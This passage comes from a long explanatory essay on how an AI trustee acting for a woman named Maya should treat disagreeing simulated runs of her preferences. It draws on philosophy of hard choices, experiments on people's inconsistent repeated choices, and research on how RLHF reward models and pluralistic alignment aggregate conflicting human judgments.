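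The experiment suggests that forced verdicts hide a good deal of indecision. Some of the 45 Mayas who chose wild land may have done so only because the simulation required an answer. But the experiment doesn't prove that the participants' preferences were incomplete. Some participants may have thought a coin flip was fairer, and others may not have wanted to "play god," a motive McElfresh and colleagues mention.

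Forced verdicts can also make a person seem less reliable than she is. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may reverse her choice later. An AI that assumes she can always compare them will treat the reversal as irrational. It may then see less reason to defer to her, although her inability to compare the options was a reason to let her decide.

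### Choices that a person has to make

Yudkowsky doubted that a grand theory of what people should want was waiting for them to discover. He thought they would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision." If he was right, an AI can't look the answer up before people decide.

Carlsmith considers a fully informed woman who is deciding what to do. If she believes she should do whatever a fully informed version of herself would do, she has to work out what that is. But she is that version, so she is back at her original question. Eventually she has to choose without trying to match another version of herself. Carlsmith thinks people partly create themselves through such choices, though he admits he has no worked-out account of how the choices avoid being arbitrary.

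One of Carlsmith's friends worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and its values. Similarly, Maya could read the records of all 100 runs and want none of the plans.

This argument also applies when the runs agree. If Maya is free to reject what her idealized selves want, she can reject a verdict that all 100 of them share, so the trustee would still have a reason to consult her. She is also free to defer to the runs, and Carlsmith allows that people may choose to treat idealized selves as advisers.

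In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang makes a narrower argument about options she calls "on a par," which can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. A thimbleful of lemon sorbet is clearly a worse dessert than a large slice of apple pie. A bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie give roughly similar amounts of pleasure, but the pleasures are so different that adding a little whipped cream to the pie needn't make it the better choice. Chang thinks many choices between careers, homes and partners are like this.

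In her view, a person in this position can create a new reason by making a commitment. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which would give them a reason to choose it that they didn't have before. They could also drift into law because it is safe or would please their parents. Drifting isn't irrational, and either choice helps make them who they are, but they put their own will behind the choice only if they commit.

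If Maya's plans are on a par, some of the simulated Mayas may have reached their verdicts by committing to one of them. The 45% for wild land would then measure how often she commits to that plan, and wouldn't show that the reasons for it are stronger. Running the simulator another thousand times wouldn't show which plan is better, because neither is better.

It is also unclear why a simulated commitment should bind the real Maya. In *Hard Choices*, the new reason a commitment creates depends entirely on the person's own will, and she can withdraw the commitment a moment later. A good enough simulation might show that Maya would commit to marrying a man she has never met, but that would not make her engaged to him.

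In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares such an AI to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor or move to a certain city. Even if these choices are good, a child who always goes along with them becomes the person the parents wanted. Chang wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and present them to people. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads on how to design such systems.

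Tossing a coin doesn't satisfy this demand. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, allows a coin toss when the better option is uncertain or the options can't be compared at all, but not when they are on a par. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means using deliberation to form a preference you didn't have before. If Sartre's student tosses a coin and joins the Free French, he still doesn't prefer fighting to staying with his mother. Wang is less strict about small choices, such as whether to vacation in Lisbon or Barcelona, where simply picking one seems fine.

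An AI could in principle resolve a hard choice by revising its own goals until it had a preference. Wang doubts that current AI systems can do this the way people do, and isn't sure we should want them to. In Maya's case it wouldn't help much anyway, because the resulting preference would be the trustee's, not hers.

A defender of the other rules could answer that Maya already made a choice when she appointed the trustee. People often hand over decisions, as when a diner asks the chef to pick the meal, and the result can still be what they wanted. This is a good answer if she knew her runs might disagree and told the trustee what to do if they did. But she asked for what she "would have wanted," which suggests she expected a single answer.

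### Delay, defaults and emergencies

Leaving the matter open has consequences too. While the trustee waits, the land stays wild, which 45 of the runs rank first and the other 55 rank last. The people who might have lived there go on paying high rents. If Maya never wakes up and the trustee never decides, the land ends up as it would have under A, which averages only 4.5.

A trustee that is prepared to wait forever therefore does better than choosing C now only if Maya has at least a 48% chance of waking, even when delay costs nothing else:

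0.48 × 10 + 0.52 × 4.5 = 7.14

A deadline removes most of this risk. If the trustee waits two years and then chooses C, the only loss is from the delay. The trustee could also make the wait less one-sided, perhaps by putting some mobile homes in the meadow and removing them later if Maya wants the land wild. This would provide some of the housing favored in some runs without cutting down the woods.

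Shutting down also affects the outcome. If a trustee suspends itself because Maya's runs are too chaotic, it stops paying the property tax, and after a few years the county might sell the land to a developer. Yudkowsky's safe failure therefore requires somebody to take over from the trustee.

If Maya is dead, waiting for her to commit herself is pointless. Her sister could decide instead, and the trustee might have good reasons to let her, but the commitment would be the sister's. The trustee would have reason to wait only if they might still learn more about Maya.

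Some decisions can't wait. A fire crew facing an approaching wildfire may need to know within an hour whether it can cut a firebreak through the woods. Wang says a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to the driver, and thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military systems. Wang thinks an AI's failure to recognize hard choices deserves the most attention where decisions are neither very frequent nor very fast.

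The trustee therefore needs another rule for emergencies, and the advice to leave things open is only a partial guide. It supports cutting a narrow firebreak rather than a wide one, since the trees will grow back sooner and Maya will have more left to decide. But if either the woods or the neighbors' houses must be lost, no option leaves the matter open, and the trustee has to fall back on something like the averaging rule.

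The trustee also can't bring Maya every hard choice. *Hard Choices* lists hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens as things that can be on a par. Looking after land involves hundreds of decisions about as minor as those, such as which bank of the stream a footpath should follow, and Maya presumably appointed a trustee so she wouldn't have to make them all.

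## Whether a person's varying choices are error or part of what the person wants

Which rule the trustee should follow depends partly on why Maya's runs disagree. The trustee can justifiably ignore a run's verdict if it results from a mistake, but not if it reflects something Maya really wants. Psychologists and economists have often asked people the same question several times. The answers show roughly how much one person's choices vary and give some clues about why.

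### Repeated choices between gambles

Many of these experiments use gambles because an experimenter can pay out real money and control how much better one option is than another. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found that people choose less consistently when two gambles are close in value. In 1969 Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and a large share of the people gave different answers to the same question. John Hey and Chris Orme found similar inconsistency in 1994 and treated it as random error around a stable preference.

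Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked whether people vary their answers on purpose. They had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between gambles that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In three of the ten questions, one gamble paid at least as much as the other in every outcome. Three more were easy, such as a choice between 100 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid 20 tokens three times out of four and 101 otherwise. The other four were hard, such as a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer gamble that paid between 32 and 56.

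The students first answered each question four times, mixed in with the others, without knowing it would repeat. On one of those occasions, they could also pay a token to have the computer toss a coin between the two gambles. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them this in advance. The table shows how many students changed their answer to at least one question of each kind.

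| Type of question | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One gamble at least as good whatever happens | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Any | 90% | 71% |

These percentages include anyone who changed an answer even once. On each hard question, between 33% and 48% of the students changed their answer when the repetitions came in a row.

The switches between repetitions in a row are striking because a student's mood and information can hardly change in a few seconds. The students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and only 2 seconds after that, about as long as it takes to move a mouse, so they were probably not thinking it through again. When the experimenters asked why, 79% of those who had switched said they had done it deliberately, mostly to hedge or to balance safe and risky gambles. One wrote, "some options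 were not clearly better, would give each a try." Of all the students, 29% paid for the coin toss at least once.

Switching makes sense as a way to create a lottery between the two gambles. The experimenters paid each student for one round of these choices, picked at random. A student who chose the safe gamble twice and the risky one once therefore had a one-in-three chance of getting the risky gamble if that question came up.

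Agranov and Ortoleva also ran three short experiments in which they asked a single question three times in a row. In one, the stakes were ten times higher, and 13 of 26 students changed their answer. In another, 16 of 47 changed their answer when choosing between different schedules of payments. In the third, 24 of 57 did so when choosing between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. This last choice is the closest to Maya's, since it sets one value against another.

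### Repeated moral choices

Moral choices vary too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognize. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

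In the uncontroversial cases, where nearly everyone favored the same patient, people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report a rate of around 10 to 18% for the controversial cases, though the averages for the individual cases that divided people run from about 10% to 14%. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. People departed from their usual answer 14% of the time in this case. Someone who does so would give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions, since 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24.

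Slips of the finger can't explain much of this inconsistency. In the second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. The number of details to compare didn't matter much, since people were consistent 99% of the time on one case where the patients differed in five details. The best predictor was how close the decision was for the person. Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each detail, then added up the weights to score each patient. On the controversial cases, people were less consistent when the two scores were close.

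Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions and analyzed the 404 people who completed at least three. On average, these people departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also checked whether each person's weights changed between sessions by estimating them separately for each one. They then split people at the median on both measures to form four groups.

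| Answers to repeated cases | Estimated weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more on the details they cared about most |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | They also simplified, but started out considering more details |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | They went on considering many details in much the same way |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | They went on considering many details but changed how much each one counted |

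Some of the apparent shift in the last group's values is probably estimation error. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of someone's weights, so the estimates will differ between sessions even if the person never changes. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who applied one fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant made the same prediction 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants. More than half of the apparent change between sessions would therefore show up in someone who never changed.

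The people who simplified are also hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or may have been working out what they cared about. An AI acting for them should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Because their choices look the same either way, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

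In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested whether reasons explain such changes. They gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then answered again about a week later. Between 8% and 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14%.

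Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain few of the changes in people's judgments. Reversals made for good reasons should have lasted, but when 241 participants answered a third time, those who had already reversed on a dilemma were much more likely to reverse again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for 19% of the reversals. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking didn't change in any clear pattern.

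Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's test of whether changes last is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose a person has a usual answer and departs from it at random. After two different answers, the latest is equally likely to be the usual one or the unusual one, so the next has an even chance of differing from it. If every change were random, then, half of all reversals would be followed by another. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the real share nearer a third, so some changes of mind may have lasted at least another week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that people often don't know why they changed their minds, so the self-reports may miss some reasons.

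### Whether people vary their choices on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva think that deliberate randomization is the main reason for the variation in their data. Of their students, 61% switched answers both when the repetitions of a question were far apart and when they were in a row, though never on a question where one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened. Only 23% switched when the repetitions were far apart but not when they were in a row, which is the pattern one would expect if passing moods or mistakes were responsible. The argument assumes that a person's tastes stay fixed while the same question is on the screen, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test would not be decisive if tastes could change from one second to the next.

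Alós-Ferrer and colleagues defend the simpler explanation that choices are noisy, especially when two options are close in value. They point out that in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions, the options were also closer in value. The average payoffs of the two gambles differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The data therefore can't show whether people vary their answers because a choice is hard in some other way or just because the options are close in value.

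This explanation does not fit well with the questions where one gamble is at least as good as the other whatever happens. In one of them, the average payoffs differed by only half a token, yet hardly anyone wavered. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same in their own data and accept that it is a problem for models that add random noise to each option's value. They prefer models in which the person's attitude to risk varies, because no attitude to risk makes the worse gamble look better. But a varying attitude to risk is not obviously a mistake. It could equally be described as a small change in what the person wants from one occasion to the next.

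To separate noise from deliberate mixing, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 103 students in Zurich answer 37 questions about gambles four times each, with the repetitions scattered. The students answered inconsistently 19% of the time. They then saw each pair of gambles again and chose one of five urns, each with four balls that each stood for one of the two gambles. A student who wanted a three-in-four chance of the first gamble could pick the urn with three balls for it. If the student had wanted the same odds earlier, they should have chosen that gamble about three times out of four.

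The students chose a mixed urn 945 times, and their earlier answers matched the urn in only 15% of those cases. Someone who privately tossed a coin with the urn's odds each time would match exactly only about 40% of the time, but that is still far more often than the students did. In 61% of these cases, the student had earlier given the same answer all four times.

Students picked a mixed urn for 51% of the questions they had answered inconsistently but for only 19% of the others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think this is because people both waver and welcome a lottery when the gambles are close in value. In a second experiment, they let 225 people delegate their choices to a free coin toss. In some rounds they halved all the prizes, which brought the gambles closer in value. People chose the coin toss in 5.5% of those rounds, compared with 4.7% of the others.

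A third experiment tested how much 221 people valued the coin toss. They chose it 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 of them never paid for it. Most people had noticed that questions were repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they hadn't, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging.

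That is quite different from the explanations Agranov and Ortoleva collected, probably because the circumstances differed. Their students knew that the same question would appear three times in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the results as convincing evidence that people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious, but add that announcing the repetition may suggest to people that they are supposed to vary their answers. A 2024 study by Shi and colleagues instead made the coin toss free and charged people a small fee to choose for themselves, and 78% took the coin toss at least once, although the procedure tended to produce pairs that were close in value for each person.

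In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's basic design in Rome with 109 students and new gambles. When the repetitions were scattered, students varied their answers to 34% of the easy questions and 38% of the hard ones. When the repetitions came in a row, these shares fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention and consider most of the remaining variation deliberate. Students also switched more when the gambles differed in eye-catching ways, such as the chance of winning nothing or of winning the top prize.

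Part of that drop occurred because the students saw each question four times in the scattered phase but only three times in a row, which gave them fewer chances to differ. Someone who picks their usual gamble 90% of the time will vary at least once in 34% of sets of four and 27% of sets of three, even if they are equally attentive in both. The students also varied nearly as much on the easy questions as on the hard ones, whereas in Los Angeles the easy questions produced almost no variation. The study is good evidence that people still vary their answers when they know a question is repeated, but it doesn't show how much of the variation is deliberate.

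Together, these experiments suggest that some people deliberately mix their answers when they know a question will be repeated, and that noise or small changes in taste explain most of the variation when they don't know. Maya's runs are more like the second situation. Each simulated Maya deliberates once and doesn't see the others' verdicts, so she can't balance her choice against theirs. She could still deliberately choose at random, but few of the people in these experiments seem to have done that.

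### From explanations to rules

The explanations predict different patterns when people choose repeatedly, and each supports a different way of acting on Maya's runs.

| Explanation | What we should see | What the trustee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error around a stable preference | Answers vary more when options are close, and people disown the unusual ones | Try to recover the stable preference |
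| Changing evaluations | Each answer fits the person's other answers at the time | Average, or sample if it can't compare scores |
| Chosen randomness | People vary their answers knowingly and pick a lottery when they can | Draw lots, with the odds the person wants |
| Incomplete preference | Answers vary, and a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice | Hold back, and let the person decide if possible |

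The most natural reading of most of the survey data is that people's choices vary because of error. If people waver mainly when two options are nearly equal in value, choosing the wrong one leaves them only slightly worse off, so the trustee could follow the most frequent verdict and not worry much about the rest.

But most of Maya's runs score A and B at opposite extremes, which doesn't fit that pattern. Noise could still be the original cause if path dependence magnified small accidents, but then the most frequent verdict might show only which accidents are common.

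Noise can also explain a wide range of results, which makes it hard to rule out. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) uses 323 earlier experiments to compare how often people choose the safer of two gambles with how often they put a higher value on it. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, half of all possible combinations of these two rates could occur. So if a simulated Maya chose one plan but scored another higher, the mismatch alone would not show that she had two conflicting sets of values.

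Noise complicates other evidence too. Agranov and Ortoleva found that students who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row were somewhat more likely to violate the standard theory of choice under risk, as one well-known model of deliberate randomization predicts. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that testing the standard theory on varying choices requires an assumption about where the variation comes from.

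Changing evaluations fit Maya's table better, since its runs fall into a few coherent groups. Whether such changes are a problem depends on the decision. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. An assistant that buys dinner should find out what the diner wants tonight. But the trustee's decision about Maya's land will last for decades, so it makes more sense to weigh everything she might come to care about than to act on whatever a single run happened to reach. That favors averaging over sampling, which is at best a fallback for a trustee that can't compare the scores.

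If Maya wanted the decision left to chance, the trustee should draw lots, but the frequencies of her verdicts might be the wrong odds. The students in Zurich often chose an urn that didn't match their earlier answers. The runs' scores for different lotteries would be a better guide. Many of the students who mixed their choices said they wanted to balance a safe gamble against a risky one. If Maya thinks that way about woods and homes, she might be happier with a plan that includes some of each.

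The trustee could test for an incomplete preference by adding an acre of woods to A and running the simulation again. If few verdicts shift toward A, Maya may be unable to compare the plans. None of the repeated-choice experiments described here used this test. Some students in Los Angeles may have been unable to compare the hard gambles, which were each attractive in a different way, and may have paid for a coin toss to avoid choosing.

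The trustee can also borrow the idea of asking the same question several times in a row. At the end of each simulated year, it could ask that Maya for her verdict ten times, starting each time from the same finished deliberation. If she chooses A every time, the difference between her and the runs that chose B must have arisen earlier in the year, not from noise at the moment of choice. If she switches between A and C, the trustee can ask her why. She might say she made a mistake, was hedging, or couldn't decide. Her explanation would be weak evidence, since people often invent reasons after the fact and a simulator might too, but her scores for the lotteries would help check it.

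### Seconds of choice and a year of reflection

All of these experiments concern quick decisions. People in the kidney studies typically spent 5 to 8 seconds on a repeated case, while each simulated Maya has a year to deliberate. It isn't obvious whether a year would make her verdicts vary more or less than theirs.

Some causes of variation should matter less over time. A person who is tired or distracted during one survey may answer differently that day, but over a year those moods would come and go many times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's overall pattern of answers to several dilemmas was fairly stable, and suggest that passing influences partly cancel out. Maya would also have many chances to notice a slip and correct it.

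Within the surveys, though, people weren't more consistent when they took longer. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people gave their usual answer 93.1% of the time overall and 92.1% of the time when they took at least nine seconds. The surveys therefore offer little support for the idea that more thought would remove the variation. They don't show that thinking makes people less consistent either, since people probably slow down on cases they find difficult. A longer deliberation also allows more path dependence, which is hardly possible in a choice made in a few seconds.

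Asking someone again a week later also differs from running a simulation again. The person may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, which would make the survey figures too low. But the person has also lived through another week of news and conversations, whereas every run starts from the same point, and this could make the figures too high. The 10 to 20% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often two of her runs would disagree.

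The stakes also differ. Laypeople were choosing between imaginary patients, and professionals who allocate real kidneys might be more consistent. The best evidence from real life comes from Germany, where applicants to medical school had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one would count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even though they were making a major decision, had plenty of time, and could have copied the same list each time.

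The contrast between clear and difficult cases is the result most likely to carry over to the simulated runs. People gave almost perfectly consistent answers to the uncontroversial kidney cases over two weeks, and the students in Los Angeles hardly ever wavered when one gamble was plainly better. So when the runs all agree, as they did about the fence, their disagreement about woods and homes is little reason to distrust them.

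## What current AI systems do with varying preferences

AI developers collect many judgments from people, though they don't simulate anyone's year of reflection. These judgments conflict, partly because people differ and partly because the same person answers differently on different days. Training has to turn them into the behavior of one system, so it in effect applies a rule for handling disagreement, whether or not anyone intended it to.

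### Training on comparisons

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Next, they have the model write pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a score called the reward to these comparisons. Finally, they train the model to produce answers with high rewards, while penalizing it for moving too far from the model trained in the first step.

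The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option form of Luce's rule, with the reward r in place of utility. Developers choose the rewards under which the comparisons they collected are most likely. The reward is the logarithm of the weight in Luce's rule.

For the last step, let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximize:

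(average of r(y)) − b × (average of ln(p(y)/p0(y)))

Both averages are over the answers that the trained model gives. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point; b sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model trained this way would never give the second answer.

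With the penalty, the best probabilities are:

p(y) is proportional to p0(y) × e^(r(y)/b)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the marginal value of probability, r(y) − b × ln(p(y)/p0(y)) − b, must be the same for every answer. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives the formula. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

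### Between sampling and the mode

Take the version of Maya who follows Luce's rule, with weights of 45, 35 and 20, and suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend each plan. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to her weights raised to the power 1/b:

| Penalty strength b | A: keep it wild | B: build homes | C: some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
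| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 0.03% |

When b is 1, the system follows the sampling rule, and as b shrinks it approaches the mode rule. When b is very large, the system stays close to the starting model, which has no information about Maya. Developers use the penalty mainly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, so its effect on her less common verdicts is a side effect.

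The starting model is rarely so neutral. If it recommends homes 60% of the time and the other plans 20% each, then with b at 1 the trained model recommends homes 62% of the time, wild land 26% and the mixture 12%. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Lowering b weakens the starting model's influence but also makes the minority's preferred answer rarer. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, that answer disappears.

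Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, which adds −ln p(y) to the reward of each answer. The probabilities that maximize the expected total are then proportional to e^(r(y)), regardless of the starting model. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's model of deliberate randomization uses the same calculation. In experiments with two fairly small language models, the remedy reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the reward's preferences by 29% and 41%.

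Whether a system should match the shares depends on what it is for. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. A model that turned a 55 to 45 split into 99 to 1 would mislead the chain. But the chain wouldn't pick the dish by drawing a customer at random. The trustee likewise needs accurate shares, even if it has no reason to choose by lottery.

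After training, anyone who runs the model can make a similar adjustment with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%. If training with b at 0.5 has turned probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% into 55%, 34% and 11%, a temperature of 2 restores the original percentages. The adjustment is exact only when the model gives its recommendation as a single token, which is roughly a word. In a longer answer, temperature changes the odds of each successive token rather than of the whole recommendation.

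### Why comparisons produce a Borda count

The Maya in the original table doesn't follow Luce's rule, and training on her comparisons gives a different result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. Often it is the identity of the person answering, but it can also be something that varies for the same person, such as the day of the week or random noise in their judgment. If the developers see only which plan Maya prefers in each comparison, her three kinds of evaluation are hidden context.

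In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. It asks students whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students have well-off parents and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth 10. On average, including it is worth:

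0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

So the chatbot should include the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward for including it is lower by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the chatbot learns to omit it. The comparisons would be exactly the same if the information were worth 1,000 to the poorer students.

The reward follows the majority when there are two options, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two it ranks them by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against each of the others. The best-fitting rewards make each option's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the options in order of their actual wins. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often.

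In the Borda count of Maya's 100 runs, which gives an option one point for each comparison it wins, A and B got 90 points each and C got 120. A and B get the same reward, and C's is higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The rewards only have to match each option's total wins, so they predict that C beats each of the others 60% of the time, although it actually beats A 55% of the time and B 65%.

Starting from a neutral model and training with b at 1 now produces a model that recommends C 43% of the time and the other two plans 29% each. With b at 0.1, the trained model recommends C 97% of the time. So a weak penalty leads to the most frequent verdict only if Luce's rule holds. Otherwise it leads to the option that wins the most comparisons, which for Maya is C, the plan that the fewest runs put first.

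The averaging rule gives the same choice here. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward always ranks options by their average utility if the hidden part of the utility acts like well-behaved random error, drawn independently for each option from the same distribution. This condition is roughly the theory of a fixed preference plus noise. It doesn't describe Maya, because the same runs score A high and B low.

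They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, when the trustee multiplied the scores of the 45 wild-land runs by 2.5, plan A replaced C as the plan with the highest average, but every run still preferred the same plan in every pair. Someone who sees only the comparisons therefore can't tell which of the two plans has the higher average.

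Ignoring intensity also has the advantage that one extreme run can't decide the matter by itself. A run in which the person comes to see the woods as sacred and scores the other plans at −1,000 produces the same votes as any other run that favors wild land. But the Borda result can still depend on which other plans are on the list. Adding A*, the wild-land plan with the footpath on the other bank, raises B's total to 1.45 but gives A and A* only 1.40 each, so B moves ahead of A.

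Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single reward. In one version, each option's scores follow a bell curve with its own center and width, and the chance that x beats y depends on how far x's center is above y's, relative to the two widths. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation r set to zero. A wide curve is a sign that something hidden may be affecting people's answers.

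They tested this on comparisons of two chatbot answers, where some people had judged which was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Their measure of how much the answers themselves explain the judgments was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that information was missing from the combined data. They then ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best of the cautious versions did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers.

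Ranking Maya's plans by their lowest scores would select C, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 0 for each of the others. The trustee can read those scores from the runs. Ranges learned from comparisons would be less reliable, because comparisons don't show how strong a preference is.

### Training models to keep the variety

Some researchers now treat disagreement as something a model should reproduce. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular viewpoint on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some reference group do.

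Under the first, Maya's trustee would show her all three plans, which fits the advice to leave the matter open. Under the second, the trustee could consult a version of Maya who cares mostly about wildlife. The third is the same as the sampling rule if the reference group is her own simulated runs.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small language model toward the third aim. The data came from opinion polls, such as one in which 54% of Americans called education spending a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. Jo measured how far the model's probability for each answer was from the share of the public who gave it, with zero meaning a perfect match.

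| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Further training, on new questions | 0.13 |

Finding the best temperature for a question requires already knowing how the public answered it, whereas the trained model did nearly as well on questions outside its training data. Temperature also can't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct a model that gives B a higher probability than A when more people choose A.

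A version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively as a side effect, though it remained coherent on other tasks. The method also requires data on how often people give each answer. Pollsters can collect this for the public by asking thousands of people, but there is no such data for the conclusions one person would reach after a year of reflection.

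Ordinary training tends to reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages, using 13 models and 15 tasks. It finds that the same method can preserve more or less variety depending on the data, so neither a high penalty nor any particular training method guarantees variety.

Training may also reduce variety more than the formula predicts. Developers sometimes use rewards that record only whether an answer is correct. All correct answers then get the same reward, so by the formula the trained model should keep its original variety among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why it may not. A real model can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly. When b is small, any gain in correctness outweighs a loss of variety, and repeating one correct answer is an easy way to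 be correct nearly every time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the rewards were the average scores in Maya's table, the system would choose C 44% of the time and A and B 28% each. That would preserve variety, but always choosing C would still earn a higher average score.

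Researchers disagree about how much variety models have lost. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give similar answers even to open-ended requests, but leaves open how much of this comes from the later stages of training. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers across twelve topics and fifteen models. Models may therefore still be able to give varied answers, even if repeating the same question doesn't bring them out.

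### Simulating a particular person

The work above concerns how a system behaves after learning from many people, but the trustee needs a language model to produce a hundred believable deliberations by one woman. In the closest existing work, researchers build simulations of real people, sometimes called digital twins, and check each simulation's answers against the person's own.

The simulations by Park and colleagues are among the most accurate. The best of them matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, while always guessing the most common answer would have matched only 59.3%, so the simulations were clearly using information about each person. They did much worse in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In those games, they came no closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice would have. The simulations tended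 to choose what would earn the most money, and people often didn't.

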